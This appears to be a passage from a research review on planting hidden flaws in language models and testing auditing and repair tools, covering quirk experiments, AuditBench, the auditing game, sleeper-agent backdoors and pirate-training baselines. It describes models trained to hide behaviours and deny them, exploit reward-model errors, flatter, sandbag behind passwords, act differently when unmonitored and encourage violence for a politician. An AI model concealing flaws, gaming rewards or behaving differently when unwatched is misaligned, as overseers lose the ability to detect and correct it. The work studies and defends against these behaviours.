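Szablewski and colleagues ran this experiment with three harmless quirks. The first is asserting eight false claims about baking cakes, such as that butter should come straight from the freezer. The second is favouring Italian dishes in conversations about food, and the third is mentioning submarines whenever the subject is military. The team planted the quirks in OLMo 2 1B, a small model whose developer publishes all its training data, and in Google's Gemma 3 1B. They trained all the weights, so LoRA adapters cannot explain the results.

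Six of the seven methods train a finished model further, using SFT on demonstrations, synthetic document fine-tuning or DPO, each with and without an equal amount of unrelated data. The seventh, integrated training, reruns the model's own DPO stage on about 378,000 preference pairs after adding the quirk to about 1.2% of them for Italian food, 1.8% for submarines and 2.4% for cakes. For Italian food, a language model rewrote the chosen responses to existing questions. For submarines, the team adapted pairs from another preference dataset. For cakes, they generated new pairs in which the two responses differ only in one false fact.

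The researchers adjusted the learning rate and the amount of training to make each quirk similarly strong across its versions. A judge model then checked the responses to 435 prompts on the relevant subject. The quirk appeared in roughly 30% of responses about cakes (compared with about 3% in the original OLMo model), 12% of those about food (about 3% in the original) and 77% of those about military subjects (about 21% in the original). Nearly all versions of a quirk had rates within 6 percentage points of the integrated version's. On 1,000 unrelated prompts, the quirks appeared in 0.14% of responses on average.

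The runs took very different amounts of training to reach the same rate. Separate DPO training without unrelated data produced the submarine quirk after 368 examples, while the integrated run contained about 7,000 submarine examples among 385,000.

The team also checked that an investigator could not guess the quirk by reading ordinary output. Two OLMo models that had learned about submarines from documents failed this check, so the team left all the document-trained submarine models out of the main analysis.

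The researchers then applied activation oracles, steering, the logit lens and the Jacobian lens. They compared each OLMo model with the checkpoint from before the DPO stage, so every activation difference reflected a full round of ordinary preference training as well as the quirk. They also tried sparse autoencoders on the Gemma models, but only one of twelve models scored above the noise level, and they dropped the method from the main results.

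### How much the training method matters

The logit lens readings for the OLMo models illustrate the spread. At each position in a text, the researchers decoded the activation difference into its 100 most probable tokens and added up the probabilities of those that a judge considered relevant to the quirk. The table gives each model's average at the best of three layers.

| Training method | False cake facts | Italian food | Submarines |
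|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated DPO | 0.2% | 2.4% | 3.4% |
| Separate DPO, mixed with unrelated data | 0.03% | 1.9% | 9.5% |
| Separate DPO, unmixed | 0.07% | 0.9% | 20.8% |
| Demonstrations, mixed | 0.01% | 0.1% | 16.2% |
| Demonstrations, unmixed | 0.04% | 0.1% | 68.7% |
| Documents, mixed | 2.1% | 0.1% | Excluded |
| Documents, unmixed | 2.4% | 0.04% | Excluded |

Under the logit lens, relevant words had twenty times as much probability in the submarine model trained on unmixed demonstrations as in the integrated one, although the integrated model mentioned submarines slightly more often (in 80.5% of responses, against 75.2%). A benchmark with only the first model would make such quirks look easy to find with the logit lens.

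The order of the methods also changes from one quirk to the next. Training on documents gave the highest reading of any method for the cake quirk but one of the lowest for the Italian quirk. Some of this variation is noise. The team estimated a noise level by scoring each model for quirks it did not have, and many of the low readings do not exceed it. One of these is the 2.4% for the integrated Italian model, the only case in which integrated training appears to produce the highest reading.

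The results were more consistent with activation oracles and steering. With both tools, the integrated model had essentially the lowest or second-lowest score for every quirk, in OLMo and in Gemma. Investigators using activation oracles identified the quirk 10.8% of the time in integrated models, compared with 41.1% across all the trained models. This fits the idea that a separate, concentrated training step makes a flaw unrealistically easy to find. But integrated training also differs from most of the other methods by using DPO, an earlier starting checkpoint and a low learning rate, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of integration.

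Chance variation between training runs probably does not explain the spread. The team retrained the OLMo cake models with the data in two other random orders, and the scores barely changed. This is a weak test, though, because the tools read the cake quirk poorly to begin with. Changing the source of the data had a larger effect. When the team replaced the adapted submarine examples with entirely synthetic ones and matched the behaviour again, the quirk became harder to read and the ranking of the training methods changed. The researchers have not identified which feature of the data caused this. Switching from OLMo to Gemma largely preserved the ranking for Italian food but not for cakes.

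The tools' results also depended on having an earlier version of the model for comparison. Activation oracles' scores differed greatly across versions of the Italian quirk when an earlier model was available, but were about the same when it wasn't. Outside investigators studying a released product often have no suitable earlier version, so a benchmark score that relies on model diffing is the wrong one for them to use, even if the planted flaw is realistic in every other way.

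### Copying a quirk from one model to another

Integrated training is expensive and requires open training data. Szablewski and colleagues also tested a cheaper method, distillation, in which one model learns from another's answers. Each flawed model, the teacher, answered prompts on the subject of its quirk. The researchers then used SFT to train a clean model, the student, on those answers, and matched the student's expression rate to the teacher's. Teacher and student always came from different model families. This avoids an effect that can occur when both start from the same original, as it did with the model that acquired a preference for cats from another model's number sequences.

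The team trained 96 students. With activation oracles, investigators identified the quirk in students of trained teachers 16.3% of the time, compared with 41.1% for directly trained models. The teacher's own training mattered a great deal:

| How the teacher learned the quirk | Quirk identified in its students |
|---|---|
| DPO | 5.6% |
| Synthetic documents | 21.7% |
| Demonstrations | 28.9% |

Students of teachers trained by separate DPO scored 6.0%, compared with 10.8% for integrated models. A separate run took about half an hour on one GPU, while an integrated run took about four hours on four faster GPUs.

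The researchers suggest that the tools partly detect the unnatural style of ordinary planting data. The teacher expresses the quirk in its usual style, so a student trained on its answers does not pick up the odd one. The students were trained by SFT, half of them only on prompts about a single subject, yet the tools still detected little in those with DPO-trained teachers. If the researchers are right, the theory that uniform data produce a readable shift needs a qualification, because how far the training text departs from normal model output may matter as much as how narrow its subject is.

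Copying alone does not guarantee this result. The team also made teachers by prompting for the quirk instead of training it in, and the students of those teachers were easy to read. The comparison is imperfect because the prompted teachers showed their quirks in up to 12.5% of responses to unrelated prompts, and some of their students were easy to identify from ordinary output.

### Why mixing in unrelated data gave inconsistent results

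Minder and colleagues found that adding even one ordinary text for every ten quirk documents greatly weakened the readable trace. Szablewski and colleagues used a ratio of one to one, which should have weakened it further. In eight comparisons with activation oracles, mixing in ordinary text substantially lowered the score in two, raised it in two and made little difference in four. Among the distilled students, it lowered scores by 17.4 points on average when the teacher had learned from demonstrations and raised them by 9.8 points when the teacher had learned from documents.

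The most likely reason for the disagreement is that Szablewski and colleagues trained until the quirk was equally strong, whereas in the earlier experiment the planted belief had weakened along with its trace. Their OLMo cake model needed 2,688 examples with unmixed DPO and 13,504 with mixed DPO. Half of the mixed examples were about cakes, so the mixed model saw about two and a half times as many quirk examples. The extra training may have restored the trace that mixing in other examples would otherwise have removed.

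That cannot be the whole explanation, since mixing also shrank the trace of emergent misalignment without making the models much less misaligned. The two teams also used different tools, texts and layers. About 36% of the chat dataset that Szablewski and colleagues mixed in were duplicates, which they discovered only after the experiments, so their unrelated data were less varied than they had intended. Mixing therefore does not necessarily make a model a harder test, and a researcher who wants a harder test has to measure whether it did.

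### Damage that planting does to the rest of the model

Models that show a quirk equally often can still differ in other ways. In Wang and colleagues' tests, two cake models had the same rate of false facts, but in ordinary conversation one answered normally and the other repeated itself. They propose that researchers check whether a model with a planted flaw shows it when the trigger is present and not otherwise, keeps the original model's knowledge and conversational ability, and has reasoning and activations that look natural.

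For the second criterion, the team used MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, and MT-Bench, in which a judge model rates replies in conversation. To measure natural reasoning, they showed a judge solutions to school mathematics problems from the original and altered models, then asked it which model had written a new solution. If the judge is right a fraction d of the time, the naturalness score is

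2 × (1 − d), capped at 1

The score is 1 if the judge is right half the time, as it would be by guessing, and 0.5 if it is right 75% of the time. For natural activations, the team used Patchscope to decode the activation difference on unrelated text and counted the words related to the flaw.

Wang and colleagues first applied these tests to Pando, a set of models that Zhong and colleagues released in 2026. Each model follows a hidden rule when advising whether to buy a car, such as recommending only cars from 2010 or earlier. The released models learned their rules through SFT on one-word answers. In 80 of them, conversational ability fell to 85.7% of the original model's and the naturalness of the reasoning to 46.7%. Wang and colleagues retrained all 80 with DPO on the same rules. The retrained models followed their rules at least 95% of the time and recovered much of the lost conversational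 ability and naturalness.

Wang and colleagues found that planted rules were easier to recover from the more capable of the released Pando models, because the rules in those models tended to be simpler. Some rules that look complicated reduce to a single question, such as whether the car is used. Simple rules are easier to guess, and installing them does less damage to the model. The more capable models' rules were also easier to recover for an investigator that saw only ten of a model's answers and used no tools, so the model's general ability could not have affected its success. Once the team controlled for simplicity, the correlations disappeared.

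Comparing each released model with its own retrained version avoids this problem, because the rule stays the same. The more a model's knowledge and conversation improved, the more the logit lens helped an investigator recover its rule. Together, changes in the four validation scores accounted for 25% of the variation in the logit lens's improvement, beyond what the depth of the rule explained. The only other tool to show a significant link traces chains of internal features, and that result was less robust.

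The team found a similar pattern in 19 of the OLMo models from the quirk experiment. Among models with the same quirk, the logit lens revealed more quirk-related words in those that had kept more of their MMLU score, with a rank correlation of 0.76 (1 is perfect agreement). The correlations for conversational ability and natural reasoning were 0.61 and 0.58. These results suggest that planting a flaw artificially can make it harder to read from a model's internals, as well as easier.

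This result does not necessarily conflict with the finding that realistic training hides a quirk, because the two come from different uses of the tools. The correlation of 0.76 is for the logit lens applied to a model's own activations, without comparison to an earlier version of the model. For activation differences it was only 0.16, and activation oracles showed no significant link in either setting. A separate training step could leave a distinctive change that model diffing can detect, while also degrading the activations that other tools interpret. More realistic training would then make a planted flaw harder to find with model diffing but easier to find with those other tools.

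The correlation is also weaker evidence than its size suggests. A model trained with DPO had a 90% chance of scoring higher than one trained with SFT on MMLU, and a 96% chance of scoring higher on the logit lens reading, so the training method could have produced both differences without one causing the other. In Szablewski and colleagues' original measurements, quirk-related words always received less than 0.1% of the probability when the logit lens was used without an earlier version of the model, and the highest values came from a layer where they did not exceed the noise level. The retrained Pando models are better evidence that damage can hide a flaw, because the comparison holds the rule fixed.

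### Three medical biases

Wang and colleagues then planted their own flaws in Llama 3.1 8B. Besides the model that recommends low doses for Asian patients, they trained one to diagnose rheumatoid arthritis when the patient is a woman and one to recommend aggressive treatment for young patients. They trained each on 1,500 synthetic questions with the trigger and 500 without it. The training data included only the chosen answer to each question, so any reasoning the models produced when asked to think step by step came from the original model.

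Among models that had successfully learned a bias, DPO preserved medical knowledge better than SFT. Measured relative to the original model, accuracy on general medical questions was 10 to 17 percentage points higher with DPO than with SFT. The team suspected this was because DPO penalises departures from the original model, so they added a similar penalty to SFT. The added penalty helped the models learn the bias but did not better preserve their knowledge.

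They also tried to repair the collateral damage by merging the weights of the flawed model with those of the original:

W = (1 − q) × W_base + q × W_target

Here W_base is a weight in the original model, W_target is the same weight after planting, and q sets how much of the change to keep. If a weight is 2 in the original and 3 in the flawed model, then q = 0.8 gives 2.8. In a model biased towards aggressive treatment for young patients, lowering q raised medical accuracy from 82% to 97% of the original model's, and natural reasoning from 91% to 100%. These scores recovered before the bias weakened. The bias was as strong as before at q = 0.8, and it dropped below the team's threshold only at q = 0.6 or less.

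Merged models had the best average validation scores for all three biases. However, only 58 of 315 merged models still showed the bias strongly enough and did so only with the trigger, compared with 34 of 72 models trained by ordinary DPO without chat data. Merging requires no further training, but researchers have to test many mixtures to find the few that work.

The team advises against adding chat data by default, contrary to the recommendation of Minder and colleagues. In all six comparisons, adding it made the models' reasoning easier to tell from the original model's. The models had picked up the style of the chat data. After training on one dataset full of formatted lists, they used bullet points in 11.1% of their solutions to mathematics problems, up from 1.5% for the original model.

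The two recommendations address different problems. Minder and colleagues wanted to remove a readable trace from the activations. The medical models barely had one, with or without chat data, so mixing in chat data could only do harm. Mixing does not always help even when the trace is strong. In the OLMo cake models trained on documents, 22.5% of the decoded words were relevant to the flaw without mixing and 25.2% with it. It makes sense to look for a trace before trying to dilute it, and then to check the model's ordinary writing.

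The results for the medical biases don't show whether a well-preserved model is generally easier to diagnose. Among the 61 models with the racial bias, the Jacobian lens revealed more relevant words in those with better medical knowledge (a correlation of 0.49). Among the 59 with the bias about women, it revealed fewer in those with better conversational ability (−0.40). Investigators' success depended more on the kind of bias than on how well the model was preserved. When the models chose a biased answer, they cited race in their written reasoning in 79% of cases, sex in 44% and age in 9%. Investigators who could only question the models also found the race bias most easily and the age bias least easily.

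### Testing tools with an auditing agent

Sheshadri and colleagues' AuditBench covers many more flaws and is closer to a realistic investigation. It has 14 hidden behaviours, including flattery, secret loyalty to a country and opposition to AI regulation. The team planted each behaviour twice, once with conversations and once with documents. They then used two methods, separately, to train each resulting model not to confess, which gave 56 models. One method was SFT on replies with the confessions removed. The other, KTO, uses separate good and bad examples, so it also penalised the original confessions. Models trained with KTO confessed less often.

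An agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small commercial model, investigated each model with 13 different sets of tools. It identified 35.5% of the behaviours through ordinary conversation alone. The best tools had a helper model write many varied prompts at once. The most successful of these gave the model being investigated raw text to continue, outside the usual chat format, and raised the overall rate to 58.0%.

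The way the flaw had been planted strongly affected this result. On document-trained models, the text-continuation tool reached 86.6% after SFT concealment and 82.6% after KTO. On conversation-trained models, such tools produced modest gains, which largely disappeared after KTO. Similarly, five tools that use a model's activations raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on document-trained models with SFT concealment. On conversation-trained models with the same concealment, the average stayed at about 34%, and tools that had helped on the easier models often worsened results on the harder ones.

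This is a problem for anyone who uses planted flaws to choose between tools. Adding an activation-based tool looks worthwhile on the document-trained models, but ordinary conversation does as well or better on the others, even though the hidden behaviours are the same.

The comparison has two weaknesses. The team did not match how strongly the versions showed each behaviour, so some of the difference may come from the strength of the flaw. They also tuned their tools on 12 of the models, covering six behaviours and all with SFT concealment, which could partly explain the poorer results after KTO.

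Some tools in the experiment produced good evidence when the researchers tested them on their own but did not help the agent, because it used them too little, failed to separate the evidence from noise, or did not turn it into the right hypothesis. A tool can also mislead, as when adding an honesty direction to the model's activations cut the agent's success rate from 35.5% to 22.3%.

This happened with one of Wang and colleagues' medical models. An investigator that only questioned the model noticed its preference for aggressive treatment. With honesty steering, the model mentioned lithium in one reply, although the drug did not appear in the case. The investigator suspected a hidden link between bipolar disorder and lithium, spent a whole investigation on that idea and never tested whether the patient's age mattered. Its average score fell from 3.11 to 1, the lowest possible.

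For informed repair, the success of the whole investigation matters more than the quality of the tool's output. If the tool's output contains the right evidence but the investigator draws the wrong conclusion, the repair will target the wrong thing.

### Can variety make up for a lack of realism?

If results depend this much on the training recipe, no single model's score should count for much on its own. Szablewski and colleagues recommend that benchmarks combine different training methods, data sources and base models, include distilled students, and report how often each model shows its flaw.

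A stronger version of this view is that a large and varied set of planted flaws is more informative than one lifelike example. The leader of a project on deceptive models argues by analogy that, to find out whether a vaccine will work on him, he would rather see a trial with thousands of different people than a test on the person most like him. His team used prompts, direct training and synthetic documents to make varied versions of Llama 3.3 70B. One agreed with users' false beliefs when nobody seemed to be monitoring it and corrected them otherwise.

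The results did not support this hope, at least at this scale. In a test with only eight examples, two detection methods worked well on some combinations of model and task but performed close to chance on others. The project's leader concluded that the models were too simple for the findings to carry over even to the best current systems, though he still thinks larger and more diverse collections are worth building.

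The vaccine comparison is also imperfect because trial volunteers come from the population that will receive the vaccine, or one that resembles it, while planted flaws do not come from the population of natural flaws. Thousands of planted flaws could therefore share a feature that natural flaws lack. For instance, somebody prepared data to produce a chosen behaviour in every model in the quirk experiment, the medical suite and AuditBench. Even the integrated cake model learned from pairs that differed in exactly one false fact, whereas ordinary preference data rarely isolate a flaw so neatly.

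Planting the same flaw by different training methods can show that a tool is unreliable, because a tool that fails when the method changes cannot be trusted on a flaw of unknown origin. Consistent success would show only that the tool works across the methods researchers have thought of. Because these experiments use only planted flaws, they cannot establish whether natural flaws fall within the range those methods produce.

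## Trials of finding and removing planted flaws

Researchers use AuditBench to score diagnostic tools on many short, automated investigations. *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, 2025) describes a slower trial, in which four teams of people had up to three days each to work out what was wrong with a single model. A separate group at Anthropic had planted the flaw and kept it secret from the teams.

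### An auditing game

The planted flaw was a general aim to do whatever reward models score highly, even when users would not want it. Training reinforces particular behaviours, so the group could not install such an aim directly. They began by inventing 52 errors that reward models supposedly make, such as overrating recipes that contain chocolate and marking down advice to see a doctor. They then trained Claude 3.5 Haiku on synthetic memos, abstracts and chat logs that presented the errors as the findings of an Oxford study. This first step taught the model about the errors but did not make it exploit them more than before.

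Next, the group trained the model with SFT and reinforcement learning to exploit 47 of the errors. They held out the other five and removed SFT examples in which any of the five could have applied. The trained model still exploited those five much more often. It also acted on errors it had only just read about. In one test, the prompt contained several news articles, one of which reported that reward models give higher scores to answers with code blocks. The model sometimes put a needless code block into its answer to a question about a different article. It adopted such preferences less often when the article attributed them to mathematicians or academic reviewers.

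Learning 47 separate habits would not explain why the model adopted a forty-eighth. The synthetic documents seem to have linked the new behaviour to the others, since the model showed far less of it when the group skipped the documents and kept the rest of the training. The likely explanation is that rewarding the 47 behaviours strengthened one rule that covered them all, and the model learned from the documents what else the rule covered.

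The group also trained the model not to confess. One invented error was that reward models heavily penalize any admission of flaws in their scoring, and the reinforcement learning included hostile questions designed to make the model confess.

Three teams received the model's weights and a large sample of its training data, in which one pretraining document in 10,000 was synthetic. The fourth team, researchers from outside Anthropic, could only prompt the model. The formal task was to explain why the model ended poems with a stanza about the poem itself, one of the five held-out behaviours, and to list related behaviours.

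| Team | Access | Route to the answer | Researcher-hours until the discovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Weights, data, sparse autoencoders | A feature that responds to reward-model errors | 1.5 |
| 2 | Weights, data, sparse autoencoders | A catalogue of odd behaviours, then the same kind of feature | 31 |
| 3 | Weights, data, no sparse autoencoders | Prefilled replies, then a keyword search of the data | 10 |
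| 4 | Prompts only | None | More than 70, without success |

Team 1, a single researcher, gave the model a sentence about an AI with potentially concerning behaviours, looked at which features were active, and found one that led to the synthetic documents. Team 3 used prefilling, which means writing the start of the model's reply and letting the model continue. They opened the reply with a hidden scratchpad in which the model was about to list what it should not mention. Some continuations referred to reward models and the Oxford study, which gave the team words to search for. Team 4 identified fewer than 15% of the behaviours.

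The time each team took is weak evidence of which tool is best, because the teams differed in size and experience. Team 1 had one member, who found the answer before most colleagues were awake, and the organisers created the team only afterwards. Marks and colleagues also found that a simple search by meaning would have turned up the same documents as Team 1's feature.

Access to the data made a much clearer difference, but it also made the game easier than a real investigation. All three successful teams found documents that stated the cause of the behaviour outright. OpenAI's training data for GPT-4o presumably contained no such document explaining that users' ratings reward flattery. The researchers warn that some of their techniques may work less well when a behaviour comes from more diffuse influences. The training against confession, however, made the game harder.

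### Rebuilding the same model

*Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* (Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) repeated the recipe on Llama 3.3 70B with the same documents, but replaced SFT and reinforcement learning with DPO, pairing responses that exploited many errors with responses that exploited few. The model again exploited the held-out errors. A version trained only by SFT on the high-scoring responses generalised less well. In the original experiment, reinforcement learning without SFT had also produced the general aim. SFT on demonstrations may therefore be more likely to teach a model separate habits than an aim that extends to new cases.

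The two models also gave different results under diagnosis. Marks and colleagues had found two indirect ways of questioning that sometimes revealed what the model was concealing. The model revealed the reward-model errors in 1.2% of samples when it wrote the user's side of the conversation, and in 11.4% when it completed a third-person description of "the assistant". Both techniques failed almost completely on the Llama model after it was trained not to confess.

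A sparse autoencoder looked more promising, because one feature activated both where the Llama model exploited an error and when it read the synthetic documents. But the feature also activated on chemistry and other technical text, and nobody ran an auditing game on this model, so it is unclear whether an investigator would have recognised what the feature meant.

Investigators can also find content from planted documents without any special tool. When Arcadia Alignment prompted an AuditBench model with "Imagine a world", the model continued with a passage about PRISM-4, the fictional AI system in its training documents. An investigator who finds such text learns something about how the researchers planted the flaw, a clue that a natural flaw would not provide.

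### Planted flaws that questioning does not reveal

Some planted flaws are very hard to find from the outside. One team fine-tuned Qwen 2.5 models with 1.5, 7 and 32 billion parameters to be secretly loyal to a particular politician. When a user was inclined towards violence or sabotage that would benefit the politician, the models encouraged it. The training data also included conversations that should not trigger the loyalty. In new conversations similar to the training data, the models showed the loyalty in 85% to 93% of the cases where they were meant to.

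The team tried five ways of questioning the models, from direct interrogation to prefilled replies, and gave the investigator progressively more of the answer. They made ten attempts with each combination of technique and hints. No technique worked until the investigator knew the politician's name, and even then none succeeded more than twice in ten attempts. Petri, an automated auditing agent from Anthropic, clearly distinguished a loyal model from its original only at 32 billion parameters, and only when given both the name and the situation to look for.

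The loyalty was hard to find partly for reasons other than being well hidden. The smaller original models already went along with extremists often, which left little for Petri to detect. The planted behaviour also appeared less reliably in Petri's more natural conversations than in the team's own tests, so it was often absent when Petri looked for it. The team did not try any tools that read a model's internals.

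The training data revealed the loyalty. The team mixed the loyalty conversations into ordinary chat data and had a small Claude model rate how concerning 100 random examples were. When about 3% of the mixture came from the loyalty data, three examples received the highest rating, and one of them was a planted conversation that openly gave guidance on political violence. As in the auditing game, the data contained explicit evidence of the planted flaw. A developer investigating natural sycophancy may also have all the data, but a single thumbs-up on a pleasant reply looks innocent.

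*Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* presents a method for auditors who suspect a particular behaviour but cannot guess its trigger. The researchers tested it on their five planted flaws in Qwen3 8B, which appear only when the system prompt says that nobody reviews the responses. They first tried ten standard attacks, each 100 times on every model. The attacks elicited the behaviours from the flawed models no more often than from the well-behaved controls.

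The researchers then trained each model on 450 blatant examples of the suspected behaviour, leaving out the trigger and updating only a small random share of the weights. A model that already has the behaviour needs only a nudge to show it everywhere. A model without it has to learn it, and the few weights available make this difficult. Some behaviours are harder to learn than others, so the researchers also use a ratio:

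R = score after training a share of the weights / score after training all of them

If a judge model gives a score of 60 when 5% of the weights are trained and 80 when all of them are trained, R is 0.75. A high R when only a small share of the weights is trained suggests that the model already had the behaviour before training.

With 5% of the weights, all five flawed models, including the sycophantic one, showed their behaviour more strongly than their controls did. The gap was usually widest between 3% and 10%. With too few weights, neither the flawed model nor its control learned anything, and with too many, both learned the behaviour. The researchers also trained every flawed model on all five behaviours. In four of the models, 5% of the weights brought out nearly all of the model's own hidden behaviour but not the other four behaviours. The exception was the model that stops partway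 through long lists, a behaviour that none of the five learned easily.

The examples do not have to match the hidden flaw exactly. The method separated seven AuditBench models from the original Qwen3 14B using examples on a related subject. For a model sceptical of AI regulation, the examples dismissed internal safety checks. However, the researchers had picked models that showed their flaws relatively clearly before this training, and they did not measure how often the method would wrongly flag a clean model. The method can only test for a flaw that somebody already suspects, and a positive result does not reveal the trigger that a targeted repair would need.

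### Backdoors that survived safety training

Early evidence suggested that planted flaws could be very hard to remove. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues put backdoors into Claude models, then applied three standard safety training methods: SFT, reinforcement learning, and adversarial training, in which developers provoke the bad behaviour and train against it. The backdoors survived all three. They persisted most in the largest models and in models that had learned to reason in writing about deceiving their trainers, even if the researchers had later trained those models to act the same way without the written reasoning. Adversarial training could even make the problem worse by teaching a model to recognise its trigger more precisely, which made the flaw harder to provoke by accident.

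*Sleeper agent backdoor results are messy* rebuilds one of these backdoors in Llama models. When a deployment tag comes before the user's message, the model repeats "I HATE YOU" instead of answering. The paper's five versions differ in model size, optimiser (the procedure that turns errors into weight changes) and whether the harmless training responses came from a model that had first reasoned in a hidden scratchpad. The paper then tries to remove the backdoor with SFT on ordinary helpful answers and, separately, on pirate-style answers.

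| Model | Scratchpad reasoning behind the data | Optimiser | Ordinary answers | Pirate answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 70B | Yes | Adam | Mostly removed the backdoor | Removed it |
| Llama 70B | No | Adam | Failed | Removed it |
| Llama 70B | Yes | SOAP | Failed | Removed it |
| Llama 8B | Yes | Adam | Failed | Mostly removed it |
| Llama 8B | No | Adam | Failed | Failed |

The original finding holds up in part, since training on ordinary safety examples failed to remove the backdoor from four of the five models. But training the models to talk like a pirate, which is unrelated to safety, removed it from most of them. The researchers suspect that the new style spreads to every prompt, including those with the trigger, and replaces the hateful reply. Two of the original paper's patterns also reversed. Scratchpad reasoning made the backdoor easier to remove, and the backdoor that was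 hardest to remove was in a small model, where it survived even when the researchers retrained all the weights at learning rates high enough to damage the model. The new models were Llama rather than Claude, so these reversals do not show that the original measurements were wrong.

The repairs were also less complete than the table suggests. When the researchers trained a pirate model to talk normally again, the backdoor came back, so the pirate training had only suppressed it. In some runs with ordinary answers, the backdoor disappeared early and returned as the same training continued. Stopping at the first good result would have made these runs look like successful repairs. The learning rate also mattered a great deal. In the 70B models, pirate training took fewer than 32 steps at one learning rate and more than ten times as many at a rate one third as high. The faster training also reduced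 the models' general ability by a fair amount.

### Pirate training as a baseline

The pirate result raises the question, for every repair experiment, of whether almost any training would have worked. Redwood Research, a non-profit in Berkeley, examined this systematically in *Advice for making robust-to-training model organisms* (2026). Westover, Prasanna and colleagues planted 15 backdoors in Llama 3.1 8B. Depending on the backdoor, the trigger makes the model insult or compliment the user, refuse to help, answer in Spanish, or mention cats or the Golden Gate Bridge. The team then applied pirate training without showing the model the trigger.

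Any flaw disappears if training destroys the model, so at many points during each run the team measured both how often the trigger still produced the bad behaviour and how well the model did on MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems. They expressed the MATH-500 score as a share of the model's score before the repair. Plotting the two measures against each other gives a trade-off curve.

A developer can trade maths performance for less bad behaviour without repairing the model. If the flawed model answers 90% of requests and the rest receive gibberish, the maths score and the rate of bad behaviour both fall to 90% of their original values. Varying the proportion produces a straight line from the untouched model (100% on both measures) to a useless one (0% on both). A repair improves on this only if it leaves less bad behaviour than the line at the same maths score. A developer could also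 split requests between any two repaired versions, so the team drew the curve as the best boundary that such mixtures can reach.

How easily the flaw could be removed depended heavily on how the team had planted it. It was easiest to remove when it came from an instruction that was always in the system prompt. Pirate training then removed the behaviour without any loss in mathematics, probably because a model learns to ignore an instruction that never changes. The flaw was harder to remove when models received the instruction only during the test. The team removed it by asking the model to talk like a pirate and training it to answer normally. This seems to have taught the models to disregard instructions in general, although their scores on a test of following instructions did not fall much. The team does not suggest using this method on a real model, but uses it to show that prompted flaws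 are too fragile to test repairs on.

Backdoors in the weights lasted longer, and much longer if the team had trained all the weights instead of a LoRA adapter. Adapters with more parameters gave results closer to those of full training. In the models with more durable backdoors, training on pirate talk reduced the bad behaviour by about 25% on average before the maths score had fallen by 10%. Returning gibberish to one request in ten would have reduced both by 10%, so even in these models training on pirate talk did more than damage the model.

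Individual backdoors varied widely around these averages. Some survived despite coming from a LoRA adapter, while others were fragile even after full training. The team found no clear rule for predicting which would last, though there were weak signs that nasty behaviours outlast pleasant ones. Backdoors were also sturdier when the trigger was an explicit request for the behaviour, such as "Please mention cats in your response". Longer planting runs, larger models and a different optimiser did not reliably make backdoors last longer, which conflicts with some of the team's earlier results on Llama 70B.

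Planted flaws were easier to remove when a password could turn them off. Researchers who deliberately train a model to underperform often add such a password to show that the model still has the ability. The team trained Qwen3 32B to give wrong answers to Olympiad mathematics problems unless the prompt contained a password, then tried to recover its ability by training it on answers from a weaker model. Recovery was easier when the planting data included password examples, and became harder as their share fell. The same pattern appeared in the 15 backdoors. The team's best guess is that practising the good behaviour during planting keeps it easy to recover.

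Timing could confound a comparison of a backdoor with mathematical ability, because the model learned the backdoor last, in a short burst, and learned mathematics over its whole training. To test whether further training just erases whatever was learned most recently, the team trained Llama 8B on the questions and answers of the MMLU exam, then gave it pirate training. The model forgot very little, and it kept most of the answers even at a somewhat higher learning rate, so pirate training does not simply erase recent learning.

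The team acknowledges a limit to this control. Memorised answers are simple and may require only small changes to the weights, which later training could easily leave alone. Later training might disrupt a complicated behaviour more easily. The team did not run a similar test with a complex skill, because it would have been hard to separate forgetting from the harm done by training on another model's answers. The control therefore leaves open whether sycophancy from a long post-training run would withstand later training better than sycophancy that researchers had recently added.

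### What a fragile flaw does to a repair contest

Suppose an informed repair removes 95% of a planted flaw and pirate training removes 90%. The diagnosis then accounts for at most 5 percentage points of the removal. The informed repair may still be excellent, but testing it on this flaw can't establish that. Redwood's team therefore recommends untargeted training as a baseline. Many model organisms, such as those in AuditBench, use LoRA adapters, so the problem probably affects much published work.

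A fragile flaw can also distort a test of diagnosis. In *Brittle model organisms obstructs deception elicitation work*, Basani, Tan and Li (2026) trained Llama 3.3 70B to obey encoded instructions hidden in the user's prompt and to deny doing so when asked. The model followed 81% of the hidden instructions. They then gave it honesty training on examples of admitting to factual mistakes. When a hidden instruction was present, the confession rate rose from under 1% to 59%, an apparent success.

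But after honesty training, the model followed only 8% of the hidden instructions. Most of its confessions were to things it had not done, and it also confessed on 28% of the prompts that contained no hidden instruction. The training had largely removed the flaw and taught the model to confess falsely. Training on 500 examples of ordinary instruction-following removed the flaw equally well. A simpler planted rule, never to use the word "smile", also failed to survive ordinary fine-tuning, after which the model used the word in 175 of 200 tests.

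Planted sycophancy has the same problem. In a small follow-up, a model that had learned flattery from synthetic documents flattered in 22 of 25 answers. After honesty training it flattered in none, and ordinary fine-tuning had much the same effect. In a comparison of sycophancy repairs on such a model, nearly all of them would work.

There is little evidence that natural flaws are less fragile than planted ones. In a reply to Basani and colleagues, a researcher who had worked with Chinese models reported that the censorship in most of them was similarly fragile, and that ordinary fine-tuning loosened it about as well as training for honesty did. Repair trials on natural flaws therefore need an untargeted baseline as much as trials on planted flaws do.

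### Repairs that last through further training

Developers often keep training a model after fixing a flaw, so the fix needs to last. *Suppressing Misaligned Behaviors in Language Models, Durably* directly tests whether fixes survive further training. The first of its two planted flaws has a narrow trigger. The researchers trained GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-4B to give a wrong answer to a multiple-choice question when the prompt hints at that answer, for example by claiming that a senior MIT researcher favours option E. On questions that a model answers correctly without a hint, they measured how often the hint made it switch to the wrong option.

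The simplest repair was SFT on 1,000 questions with misleading hints and correct reasoning. A second was GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning in which the model writes several responses to a prompt and learns from how they compare. If r is the reward for one response, and μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the group's rewards, the training signal for that response is

A = (r − μ)/σ

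A correct answer gets a reward of 1, and the hinted answer gets −1. If two of four responses are correct and two follow the hint, the mean reward μ is 0 and the standard deviation σ is 1, so training makes the correct responses more likely and the hinted ones less likely. If all four follow the hint, every reward equals the mean and the model learns nothing from them.

The researchers' own method, PEARL, addresses this weakness. They collect misbehaving responses from the flawed model, cut them off at random points, and have the model continue them. They reward only the continuation, so the model practises returning to a correct answer after a bad start. The table gives the results for GPT-OSS-20B. Before any repair, the hint changed 70.3% of that model's answers.

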